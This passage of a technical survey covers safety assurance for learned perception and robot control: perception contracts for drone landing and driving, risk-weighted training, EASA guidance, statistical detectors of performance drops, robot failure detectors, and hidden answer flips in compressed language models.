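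The researchers tested the method on a small quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors within a region directly above the pad, 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high. The vision software located a printed marker on the pad. Most of its error came from camera images lagging behind the motion-capture system that tracked the quadcopter. The researchers trained a neural network on 5,000 measurements to draw an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. Training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position. It also penalised large ones, because an ellipsoid that filled the room would never miss but would be useless.

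If the ellipsoid fits inside a box whose size is set by the landing requirement, the quadcopter lands at its centre, just above the top of the ellipsoid. If not, it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials. When the team replaced the learned ellipsoid with a tiny one, so that the quadcopter relied on its first measurement, it failed in 9 of 10. The method doesn't guarantee that a second measurement will be better than the first, so in principle the quadcopter could keep measuring without ever landing.

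The contract was also sensitive to a setting in the camera software, the number of images held in the buffer. With the setting used in training, the ellipsoid missed the true position 0.19% of the time. As the team raised the number from one to five, the lag increased and the miss rate rose to 11.05%, even though the quadcopter, pad and marker detector were the same. An operator who changed this setting would need to collect new data, or might learn of the problem only from bad landings.

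*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a similar set to correct a car's actions. For each estimate, the method finds a range of true states that could have produced it, picks the riskiest, and has the controller act as if that state were the true one. For example, if the car ahead could be 12 to 20 metres away, the controller brakes as if it were 12 metres away.

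This is safe only if an action that works in a riskier state also works in a less risky one. That assumption is reasonable for braking but weaker for steering, because cars at opposite edges of a lane have to steer in opposite directions. If the range of possible states covers both sides of the lane, an action chosen for one edge could push the car over the other.

The team ran 54 simulated scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine clear-weather scenarios with the real vision models. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the remaining 12, the true state was sometimes outside the calculated range, so conformance had failed.

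| Steering controller | Unsafe before correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Every row used the same vision models, roads, weather and learned range of errors, but the results varied from 6 to 15, so a bound that is good enough for one controller may not be for another. One likely reason for the variation is that each controller steers the car into different positions, where the vision models make different errors. Engineers who replace a controller therefore have to repeat the correctness analysis and may also have to collect new samples.

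Aircraft navigation also uses a bound on the true state. Valentin and colleagues' integrity check rejects runway corners that don't fit together, but it doesn't bound the position error when it misses a fault. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates such bounds, called protection levels, because aviation requires a bound that also covers undetected faults. An aircraft could compare the protection level with the error it can tolerate at its current distance from the runway. In the descent described earlier, with full correction, a protection level of 12 m would be acceptable at 1,000 m from touchdown but not at 500 m.

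### Training against risk

Engineers can also use the requirement earlier, while they train the model. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate a risk function ρ(s, ε), the future cost of making perception error ε in state s. The calculation assumes a rough model of the errors that will follow. Because that model may be wrong, engineers can base ρ on the average over the worst outcomes instead of the average over all of them. The training loss for a true state s and estimate ŝ is then

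ordinary loss + λ ρ(s, ŝ − s),

where λ sets the weight on risk. McAllister and colleagues' weighted loss uses the immediate change in a car's controls, whereas ρ includes what happens afterwards.

In a simple test, a camera watches a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, an estimate of 0.4 makes the motor push it back, while an estimate of zero produces no push, so the pendulum may fall. Both estimates are off by 0.2 radians, so squared error penalises them equally, but the risk function penalises the second more. Adding risk to the loss raised the average time before failure from 234 steps to 492, in runs capped at 500 steps.

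The risk function can also guide the choice of training data. Corso and colleagues collect more images from states where the worst error would be much riskier than no error. If two aircraft are about to collide and it is too late to turn away, detecting the other aircraft changes nothing, so images from that state get little weight despite the danger. Images from a few seconds earlier get the most weight, because there is still just enough time to avoid a collision if the detector works.

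The test used a simulated aircraft that detects other aircraft with a camera and climbs or descends to avoid them. In each of 1,000 encounters, the two aircraft would come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally if neither manoeuvred. Adding risk to the loss led to slightly fewer of these near-collisions than ordinary training on evenly spread images. Choosing the training images by risk accounted for most of the improvement, reducing near-collisions by 33% on its own and by 37% when combined with the change to the loss.

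The risk function left out false alarms, on the grounds that they affect efficiency but not the risk of collision. A detector trained this way could make the aircraft manoeuvre unnecessarily, and the count of near-collisions wouldn't show it. Corso and colleagues stress that their method provides no safety guarantee, so the finished system still needs separate testing.

The same research group later turned a limit on near-collisions into a specification for the detector. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector by three numbers: its field of view and two that determine how its chance of detecting an aircraft falls with distance. A simulator estimates the probability of a near-collision for each combination, and a detector is acceptable if that probability is below a chosen threshold. A designer can therefore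 trade a wider view against a longer range.

Testing every combination on the grid took about 35 million simulated encounters. A faster method shares results between similar combinations and runs more simulations where the outcome is uncertain. On a version of the pendulum problem, it identified most of the safe combinations after 500 runs, compared with 4.4 million for the full grid.

This kind of specification is easier to meet and test than a perception contract, because it limits only how often errors occur rather than limiting every estimate. However, misses tend to come in runs, which a simulator that draws each detection independently doesn't capture.

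### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for machine learning. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed public comments in March 2026. As of September, it had not published its responses. The proposal sets general standards, and a second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. For now, developers can use the agency's concept papers. EASA describes the objectives in the second concept paper as a first set, not as definitive or detailed guidance. That paper's worked examples include a visual landing system.

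The guidance does allow for limits derived from a safe-landing requirement. In 2020, EASA and the company Daedalean proposed a W-shaped development process, which adapts the usual V-shaped sequence of design and verification to machine learning. Engineers set requirements for the system, allocate some of them to the learned component, and then verify that the component meets them. A perception contract could serve as one of these allocated requirements. Conformance would then be the test of the component, and correctness would link the contract to the system's requirements.

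EASA also distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system will operate from those that the learned component has to handle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that developers get no further guidance on how to define either, and proposes a table format. These definitions determine which states and environments engineers sample when they test conformance. Bougacha and colleagues found that studies of vision-based landing rarely describe these conditions in detail and typically rely on private data or a single simulator. Without that description, another team can't tell whether a measured conformance of 92% applies to its own runway.

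## How can a system detect that its performance has fallen?

An aircraft that passed its tests in clear weather may land less well on a snow-covered runway. Its operator can detect this by recording how each landing turns out and raising an alarm when the results get too bad, but some bad landings have to happen first. Another option is to predict a failure from the input, the model's output or the early part of an attempt, while there is still time to stop. These predictions may be least reliable in conditions that nobody has tested.

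### Comparing costs with a guaranteed limit

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) defines new environments as OOD if the policy's expected cost there is higher than in the training distribution. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 0 for picking up an object and 1 for failing to. Under this definition, a repainted building is still within distribution for a drone that flies equally well there, however different the images look.

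The expected cost in training is itself uncertain, because the robot trained in a limited number of environments and may do better in those than in others of the same kind. The team limits this uncertainty with PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics about how well learned rules carry over to new cases. They choose a probability distribution over policies, P₀, before using the training environments. Training turns it into another distribution, P, that favours low-cost policies, and they draw a single policy π from P to run on the robot. With probability at least 1 − δ,

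C_train(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R, where R = [ D₂(P‖P₀) + ln( 2√m / (δ/2)³ ) ] / (2m).

- C_train(π) is the policy's expected cost over the whole training distribution, which nobody knows exactly.
- C_S(π) is its average cost in the m training environments.
- D₂(P‖P₀) is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which measures how far training has moved the distribution over policies. It is never smaller than KL(P‖P₀). A large value means that training has fitted the policy closely to its environments, so C_S may be too optimistic.
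- The logarithm is the price of confidence, and it grows as δ shrinks.
- Dividing by 2m makes the margin smaller when there are more training environments.

Older PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the average cost of policies drawn from P. A deployed robot runs only one policy, so the team uses a newer version that applies to a single policy. The same argument gives a lower bound on that policy's cost, C_S(π) − √R.

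Let U be the upper limit and C_new the average cost of n runs in new environments. The first detector is a hypothesis test. Its p-value is the probability of an average cost at least as high as C_new if performance has not fallen. Hoeffding's inequality shows that, when C_new is above U,

p ≤ exp( −2n (C_new − U)² ).

The detector raises an alarm if this limit is below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

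The second detector calculates the smallest plausible rise in expected cost,

C_new − U − √( ln(1/δ′) / (2n) ),

and raises an alarm if the result is positive. Mirror-image tests with the lower limit can declare that performance has not fallen. If neither test is conclusive, the answer is "unknown".

The second detector raises a false alarm with probability at most δ + δ′. A separate pair of settings limits the probability that it clears a policy whose performance has fallen. "Unknown" counts as neither kind of error, so a detector that always returned "unknown" would meet both guarantees.

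### Twenty landings in fog

Suppose a drone makes 10,000 simulated training landings, each scored 0 if the drone touches down on the pad and 1 if it misses. The policy misses 6% of the time, D₂ is 10.8 and δ is 0.01. The logarithm is 21.2, so R = (10.8 + 21.2)/20,000 = 0.0016 and √R = 0.04. The upper limit on the expected miss rate is 10%, and the lower limit is 2%.

The operator decides in advance to judge the drone after 20 landings in fog, and sets δ′ to 0.04 so that the false-alarm limit is 5%. With only 20 landings, the square root in the second detector is √((ln 25)/40) = 0.28.

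| Misses in 20 landings | Average cost | Limit on the p-value | Smallest plausible rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.28 | Unknown |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.08 | −0.03 | Unknown |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Alarm |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.00005 | 0.22 | Alarm |

Seven misses give a miss rate almost six times the training rate, but neither detector raises an alarm. The detectors are this conservative because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1. When the cost can only be 0 or 1, the operator can calculate the p-value from the binomial distribution instead, and five misses would then be enough to raise an alarm.

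Clearing the drone is much harder. Its average loss would have to fall below the lower limit of 2%, so a drone that kept missing 6% of the time would almost certainly stay "unknown" however often it landed. Even a drone that never missed would need about 4,000 landings to be cleared.

The 5% limit applies to batches of landings in which performance has not fallen. The paper also treats it as the probability that a given alarm is false, which does not follow. If performance falls in only 1 batch in 100, the other 99 could produce about five false alarms for every true one.

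The guarantee assumes that the landings are independent and that the operator fixes their number beforehand. Twenty landings on one foggy evening mostly show how the drone performs that evening. An operator who repeats the calculation after every landing and stops at the first alarm is also more likely to get a false alarm.

These detectors compare a policy's performance in deployment with its performance in training, so a policy that misses half the time in both would not trigger them. An operator who has already chosen a tolerance, such as 20% misses, could use it in place of U and would not need the PAC-Bayes bound.

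### Bowls, obstacles and wind

Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up mugs, using 500 simulated mugs. An attempt succeeded if the arm raised the mug by 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it. They report an upper bound of 0.10 on the expected cost. With 500 mugs, the formula above gives a margin of at least 0.14, so they presumably used a tighter version of the bound.

When bowls replaced the mugs, both detectors raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. New mugs did not trigger them. As the mugs were placed over a wider area, the detectors raised an alarm at a range of 0.4 m in simulation and 0.5 m with the real arm.

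In the second experiment, a small drone used a depth image to choose a manoeuvre that would avoid obstacles. The penalty rose from 0 towards 1 as the drone passed closer to an obstacle. Farid and colleagues compared their method with two standard novelty detectors, maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit, which flag inputs when the policy's output does not strongly favour one manoeuvre. In one simulated test, each environment had four randomly placed obstacles. The expected penalty was almost the same as in training (0.02 lower), but maximum softmax probability flagged 100% of the test batches and MaxLogit 98.6%, while Farid and colleagues' method flagged 0.1%.

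The novelty detectors also flagged environments that were easier than the training ones. In harder environments, they had the advantage of raising alarms at smaller increases in cost, but an operator could not have told those alarms from the ones for harmless changes.

The team then flew the real drone ten times in each of several conditions. Easier environments caused no alarm. In environments with narrower gaps, the p-value could have been as high as 0.19, so ten flights were not enough for an alarm. Wind from a fan triggered both detectors at the fan's strongest setting, about 5 metres per second. The wind does not appear in the depth image, so a detector that relied on the image or on the policy's output could not have detected it.

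An alarm does not identify the cause of a drop in performance. If wind makes the drone drift towards an obstacle, the policy may still have chosen the best manoeuvre for the image it received.

This method requires the robot to measure how well it performs on each run and to complete enough runs to detect a drop. An arm that picks up mugs all day can realistically do both. A fleet of delivery drones might take years to make ten emergency landings, and each failure could hurt someone.

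### Estimating the error from the input and output

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, score a prediction before anyone knows whether it is right. Most of their models predict physical quantities, such as how a fluid will flow from a given starting state. For an input x and a predicted output ŷ, their certificate is the logarithm of the pair's probability density in the training distribution:

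log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x).

The first term is low when the input is unusual, as in novelty detection. The second is low when the output is not typical of those paired with such inputs in training.

The researchers show why the second term matters with a curve that changes slowly for negative x and oscillates rapidly for positive x. They trained a small network on 5,000 points, with negative and positive inputs equally common, so log p(x) is the same on both sides. The network fitted the slow half well but predicted values near the average on the rapid half. On the slow half, the training points lie close to a line, and a good prediction falls where the estimated density is high. On the rapid half, the estimated density is spread over a wide area, so it is low everywhere and the certificate is low too.

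A diffusion model, separate from the model under test, estimates the density after training on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. It learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by gradually removing the noise, and this process can also run in reverse. To score a new pair, the software follows the path from the pair back to noise, where the density has a known formula, and corrects for how much the path stretches or compresses the space. The software flags a prediction if its certificate is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small set of training examples, typically 32.

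Input likelihood failed most clearly in a test on simulated fluids. The training data mixed three types of flow, including one called NS-Sines, and the test data contained six. Log p(x), which depends only on the input, gave NS-Sines the highest scores of the six. But the model's errors on NS-Sines were large, because accurate predictions for this type require far more training data than the mix contained. Log p(x) correctly classified 40.4% of predictions as having small or large errors, compared with 94.7% for the joint certificate.

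Two randomly chosen test cases show how the joint certificate differs from novelty detection. It rejected a flow of the familiar NS-Sines type, where the model's error was 0.451, and accepted a flow of a type absent from the training mix, where the error was 0.020. Prior knowledge helped, though, since the researchers set the thresholds using only the other two training types and knew that the errors on NS-Sines were still large.

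Raonić and colleagues describe their argument for the certificate as heuristic. If a model's average loss is small, its loss can't be large on common pairs, because those would raise the average. On rare pairs the loss may be large or small. A high certificate is therefore better evidence of a small error than a low certificate is of a large one. In a test on waves, the method accepted 4.0% of predictions despite a large error and rejected 10.5% despite a small one.

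The certificate cannot be used to choose between models, since one network in the wave test had both higher certificates and larger errors than two others. It also misses a pure concept shift, such as one caused by worn actuators, because the input and the prediction stay the same.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine the training density with the model's sensitivity, meaning how much its output f(x) changes when the input changes slightly. For each input they calculate

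r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

Here ∇f is the gradient, which points in the direction where the output rises fastest, and ∇log p points towards more common inputs. Δf adds up the curvature of f along each input dimension. Over the training distribution, r averages zero. Over a new distribution q, its average is

−average over q of [ ∇f(x) · ∇log( q(x)/p(x) ) ],

so it responds only to the part of a shift that lies in directions to which the model is sensitive.

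For example, suppose a model predicts f(x) = x₁ − x₂, and both inputs follow independent standard normal distributions in training. The average of r stays at zero if the mean input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but becomes −2 if it moves to (1, −1). The KL divergence between the new and old input distributions is 1 nat in both cases. In a similar experiment by Kozyra and Reinert, the prediction error and the size of the TASTE score peaked for shifts along (1, −1), while a score based on density alone hardly varied with direction.

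In practice, ∇log p comes from a learned model and is only approximate. Kozyra and Reinert therefore subtract the average score on held-out training data, which keeps the expected result at zero when there is no shift. They use the same data to set a threshold with a chosen false-alarm rate.

Sensitivity can still differ from error. In the example, the score would change even if f were exactly right for the new inputs. If a feature that the model has learned to ignore began to matter, the TASTE score would not change, because the model has no sensitivity to that feature.

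Both the joint certificate and TASTE concern prediction error, not downstream utility. The "task" in their designers' term "task-aware" is prediction, and neither method accounts for how a drone uses the prediction.

*Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) estimates how far a long simulation has drifted from the truth. A single model learns to move a physical system forwards or backwards in time. After a number of steps forward and the same number back, the system should return to its starting point, and the score is the size of the mismatch. For simulated magnetised fluids, the score had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true error among simulations of equal length. It also separated an unfamiliar flow from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.98. A small mismatch does not prove that the error is small, because the forward and backward errors can cancel out.

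### From prediction error to collisions

An earlier method, from *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018), does predict a downstream outcome. It estimates whether a ground robot will collide if it carries out a planned series of actions. A generative model trained on familiar images first converts the camera image into several familiar-looking versions, and a collision predictor then assesses each one. If only the wall colour is new, the versions may differ in colour but lead to the same prediction. An unfamiliar obstacle should produce different predictions across the versions, which makes the robot more cautious.

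This approach improved the trade-off between the time the robot could drive by itself and the share of crashes it avoided. It assumes that new images look different from familiar ones but vary in the same underlying ways, such as where the obstacles are. The team offers no guarantee for images that break this assumption.

A planner can also use an ordinary estimate of prediction error. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, define competence as the probability that a vision model's label is correct. They also estimate how familiar each region of the image is, and their planner can avoid paths through unfamiliar regions. In a simulated lunar landscape, the vehicle had far fewer collisions with obstacles that were absent from the training images. The familiarity score does not depend on where the vehicle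 is going, but it becomes relevant to navigation when the planner compares it with a possible path.

### Robot arms that fail partway through a task

Much recent work concerns robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in as many as 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. A failure detector monitors each attempt as it happens, so it may raise an alarm after the robot's first mistake but before the attempt ends.

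Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built FAIL-Detect, a detector of robot failures that learns only from successful attempts. Its best-performing score measures how unusual the robot's current observations are. To set the alarm threshold, the team uses conformal prediction, which uses past scores to set limits with a known error rate. They record how the score varies over time in a separate set of successful attempts and set a limit above it. A new successful attempt will stay below the limit throughout with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α.

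This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It also requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new successes come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not interrupted. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures use whichever score did best in each test, so an engineer who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how a detector trades missed failures against needless interruptions, which matters to the operator. A detector that catches 60% of failures and interrupts 10% of successes gets 75%, as does one that catches 90% and interrupts 40%.

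The false-alarm limit failed when real robots started in unfamiliar conditions. In one test, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, and in another it had to clean up a spill with a towel of a new colour. With limits set in familiar conditions, most scores flagged most attempts, sometimes including nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Setting the limit from successes in the new conditions helped, but an operator would have to collect those successes first.

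*SAFE* also learns from failures. It reports that when a policy is failing, its internal features tend to fall in the same region, even across different tasks. A small network, trained on attempts at several tasks, turns these features into a failure score. It was tested on tasks it had not trained on. The table shows the average AUROC in simulation, as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

| Method | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
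|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, simpler network | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| *SAFE*, recurrent network | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Distance to nearest stored features | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| FAIL-Detect's best score, adapted | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Random network distillation, adapted | 74.6 | 66.0 |

On familiar tasks, a simple distance was almost as good as *SAFE*, and most of *SAFE*'s advantage appeared on new ones. The researchers had adapted all three other methods to use failures as well as successes, so the comparison does not show how those methods would do with successes alone. For one policy, checking whether successive plans agreed worked slightly better than *SAFE* on new tasks.

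*SAFE* depends on new failures resembling earlier ones. It also sets its alarm threshold using familiar tasks, so its formal guarantee on false alarms may not hold for new tasks.

*SAFE* treats every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, including the normal movements before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this without asking people to mark the moment of failure. During training, the highest failure score in a failed attempt has to exceed the highest in a successful one. Within a failed attempt, the scores also have to be higher on average after their sharpest rise than before it. Its balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 percentage points higher than the best competing classifier's.

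The same study shows that novelty detection can do badly on new tasks. With a policy that succeeded in 51% of attempts, five novelty detectors had balanced accuracies of 53% to 76% on familiar tasks. On new tasks, four of the five scored between 49% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best scored 64%.

Some monitors need no failure data because they check progress directly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which requires only successful attempts and a description of the task. It checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, and uses a vision-language model to answer questions about the robot's progress from video. The second check is useful when a robot stalls, because its plans may be consistent even though it is making no progress.

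*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to warn of a robot's mistake before it happens. It trains one network on successes and failures to judge the current risk, and another to forecast the situation a proposed action would lead to. The robot can then assess the risk of an action before carrying it out.

Farid and colleagues suggest a similar extension of their method, which would use predicted costs instead of observed ones so that the robot would not have to fail before the system detected a problem. The guarantee on false alarms would then hold only if the predictions were accurate in the new conditions. A cost predictor that received only the drone's depth image would also have failed to detect the wind.

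## What is lost when competence is tied to one use?

Farid and colleagues' detectors did not flag harmless changes because they measured only how well a robot did its job. Those changes may not be harmless for an operator who gives the robot a different job. A measure tied to one use can also miss faults in the model, and it depends on outcomes that may be too rare to count.

### A second user for the same model

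In the land-or-abort example, an obstructed pad cost the user 9, so landing paid only if the pad was clear with probability above 0.9. Suppose a second user flies a sturdier drone over the same pads, and an obstructed pad costs only 7/3. Landing on a clear pad is still worth 1 and aborting is still worth 0. If the pad is clear with probability p, landing has an expected utility of

p − (7/3)(1 − p) = (10p − 7)/3,

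which is positive when p is above 0.7. The true probability is 0.88, so the second user should land and can expect 0.60.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a clear pad | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| KL from the truth (nats) | 0.0095 | 0.19 |
| First user: action and regret | Land, 0.20 | Abort, 0 |
| Second user: action and regret | Land, 0 | Abort, 0.60 |

An engineer who picked model B for its faultless record with the first user would give the second user the worse model. The engineer could not have foreseen this from the first user's record, because the first drone aborts whether the model predicts 0.60 or the correct 0.88.

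KL divergence ranks model A first. The second user's utilities span a range of 10/3, so the general regret bound limits that user's loss to 0.46 with model A and 2.1 with model B. But model A leads the first user to the wrong decision, so KL's ranking would have been a poor guide for that user.

Much of this loss comes from discarding information. If the operator stores each predicted probability and later learns whether the pad was clear, an engineer can rescore both models for the second user without another flight. A record of landings and aborts alone doesn't allow this. The second user may also fly in weather that the first user avoided, which even full records don't cover.

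### Errors that cancel out

An inaccurate model can still produce a good outcome. Suppose a drone's controller drifts 0.3 m to the right of wherever it aims. With a model that locates the pad exactly, the drone lands 0.3 m off centre. If an update makes the model place the pad 0.3 m too far to the left, the two errors cancel and the drone lands in the middle. Engineers who score only the landings would keep the update. When a mechanic later fixes the drift, the drone will land 0.3 m to the left, and the repair will appear to have caused the miss.

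A fallback can hide a decline in a similar way. Suppose a safety check catches 98% of a model's dangerous estimates and sends the drone up for another attempt. If dangerous estimates rise from 1% of landings to 5%, bad landings rise from 0.02% to 0.1%. In 500 landings, the operator would probably see no bad landing in either case (the chances are 90% and 61%). Repeated attempts would rise from about 5 to about 25, so counting them would give the operator a much clearer warning.

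Li and Yang describe mathematically the errors that a particular planner doesn't reveal. They compare two actions and split the perception error into a planning-critical part, which changes the difference in expected utility between the actions, and a planning-invariant part, which doesn't. In their example, a cone stands 2 to 3 metres to the car's left, but the detector places it 2 metres closer to the centre line. Measured by squared size, a third of this error is planning-critical and the rest is planning-invariant.

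The split depends on which actions the planner can choose. When the car can only drive on or brake hard, the error makes it brake needlessly, for a loss of 5. Suppose engineers then let the car move into the strip 1 to 3 metres to the left, for a loss of 1. The detector reports that strip as empty, so the car steers into it and hits the real cone, which adds a loss of 10. The total loss rises from 5 to 11, although the detector hasn't changed.

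### Changed answers behind a steady score

Researchers have measured hidden changes most thoroughly in compressed language models. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Developers usually check the compressed model by measuring its accuracy on benchmark questions.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared models quantized with six schemes to the 16-bit originals on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

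The flips nearly cancel because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. Wrong answers therefore change more often, which offsets the fact that only some of them change to the right option. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's top choice led the second by 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version of the model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right at first. Then 30 become wrong, and 53 of the 400 wrong answers change. If 40% of those 53 change to the right option, 21 become right. Accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, although 51 answers have flipped.

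Dutta and colleagues also calculated the KL divergence from the original model's output distribution to the compressed model's, averaged over tokens (words or parts of words). On MMLU, ranking the compressed models by KL gave almost the same order as ranking them by their share of flips, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

This calculation uses the original model's distribution as the reference, rather than the true distribution. KL is easy to compute this way because both models' distributions are known and no repeated labels are needed. A drone operator could use the same method to compare an old and a new vision model on unlabelled images of fog, but the comparison can't show whether either model is right. KL would be positive even if compression corrected some of the original model's mistakes.

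Some of the hidden changes did affect users. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, the same Llama 2 model scored 7.43 out of 10 before compression, 7.06 with one 8-bit method and 7.02 with the 4-bit version. In one conversation, the user asked only for books published after 1980, but the 4-bit version included books from 1954. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 with the same 4-bit method, which the team attributes to noise in the grading. They accept that accuracy may be enough when a model's use closely resembles the benchmark, and that flips are only a warning.

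Accuracy can stay the same even when the model's answers change far more than these do. Suppose the original and compressed models are each right on a share α of the questions, and both are right on a share s. Then each model alone is right on α − s, and both are wrong on 1 − 2α + s. None of these shares can be negative, so s must lie between 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is larger) and α. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models with 60% accuracy, which could both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions.

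A model's scores can also shift before any of its answers change. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied models compressed to 4 bits that answer yes-or-no questions about images. Compression barely changed accuracy and flipped 265 of 9,000 answers. The scores behind the answers could still shift towards those the model gives when researchers replace the image with an average one. Such a shift does not affect a user who reads only the answers until it moves a score across the threshold between "yes" and "no".

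### What the divergence doesn't tell a user

KL revealed these changes, but it doesn't show whether they helped or hurt. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write a compressed model's benchmark score as

score = original score + V(2f − 1)/N,

where N is the number of questions, V is the number on which exactly one of the two models is right, and f is the share of those V on which the compressed model is the right one. With N = 1,000 and V = 60, the score is unchanged if f is 0.5, but it falls by 1.2 points if f is 0.4 and rises by 1.2 points if f is 0.6.

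The team tested 28 compressed versions of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Across all 28, versions with higher KL tended to have lower average scores (rank correlation −0.72). Among the 17 versions closest to the original, that correlation was zero. In that group, KL still tracked V closely (correlation 0.94) but gave almost no information about f. The researchers conclude that KL is useful for rejecting badly damaged versions but not for choosing among good ones.

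*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the first of those uses. It added increasing amounts of noise to models' parameters, and every model kept its original accuracy as long as KL stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy dropped sooner on mathematics and coding than on finding facts in a long text.

At higher values, the same KL can come with very different effects on accuracy. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared two ways of pruning a small model (removing some of its parameters). Both gave a KL of about 0.10 nats on a set of maths problems and changed nearly the same share of the model's top choices, but one cut accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

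Felicio also examined how many of a model's top choices change at a given KL, using 802 altered copies of 19 models. For small changes, the number is roughly proportional to the square root of KL, but the multiplier varies about fourfold between models and texts. One reason is that KL is an average over tokens. For example, if a 100-token passage has an average KL of 0.01 nats, about five top choices change when every token contributes equally, but only about one changes when four tokens account for all of it, with 0.25 nats each.

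Total variation doesn't have this problem, because the share of changed choices was typically about 1.05 times the total variation. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose shares of changed choices differed by at least 10%. When the two copies came from different models and texts, KL was lower for the copy with more changes in 11% of cases, and total variation was lower for that copy in 1%. When the model and text were the same, this happened with KL in 0.2% of cases. A KL figure measured on one kind of text is therefore hard to apply to another, even though its formula isn't specific to any use.

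Total variation exactly matches one use, speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token to save time. When the models sample tokens from their distributions, the chance of acceptance is 1 minus the total variation between those distributions. In tests where the models always chose their top token, total variation predicted the acceptance rate with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL, converted with a factor measured on other text, were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on maths problems and 18% to 22% on code.

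### How many landings are enough?

Compressed models can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon, but landings are slow and expensive. Suppose an operator wants to show with 95% confidence that a drone fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 landings. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, then n independent landings would all succeed with probability 0.999ⁿ. The operator needs enough landings for that probability to be 0.05 or less:

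n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The drone needs about 3,000 landings without a failure. If it fails once, the total rises to about 4,740. Even a drone that is twice as safe as required, failing once in 2,000 landings, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

Images accumulate much faster. At 30 images a second, a one-minute approach provides 1,800 of them, so two flights supply more than 3,000. But Sinha and colleagues warn that the usual assumption of independent inputs fails within a single flight. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent images that m correlated ones are worth:

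m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between the errors on two images from the same flight. If ρ is 0.1, the 1,800 images are worth about 10 independent ones, and if ρ is 0.5 they are worth 2. A faster camera hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

With ρ at 0.1, collecting the equivalent of 3,000 independent images takes about 300 flights. That is still a tenth of the number of landings, and the flights don't have to end in a landing that puts anyone at risk. The images give an error rate per image, but working out how many landings would fail as a result requires the rest of the system.

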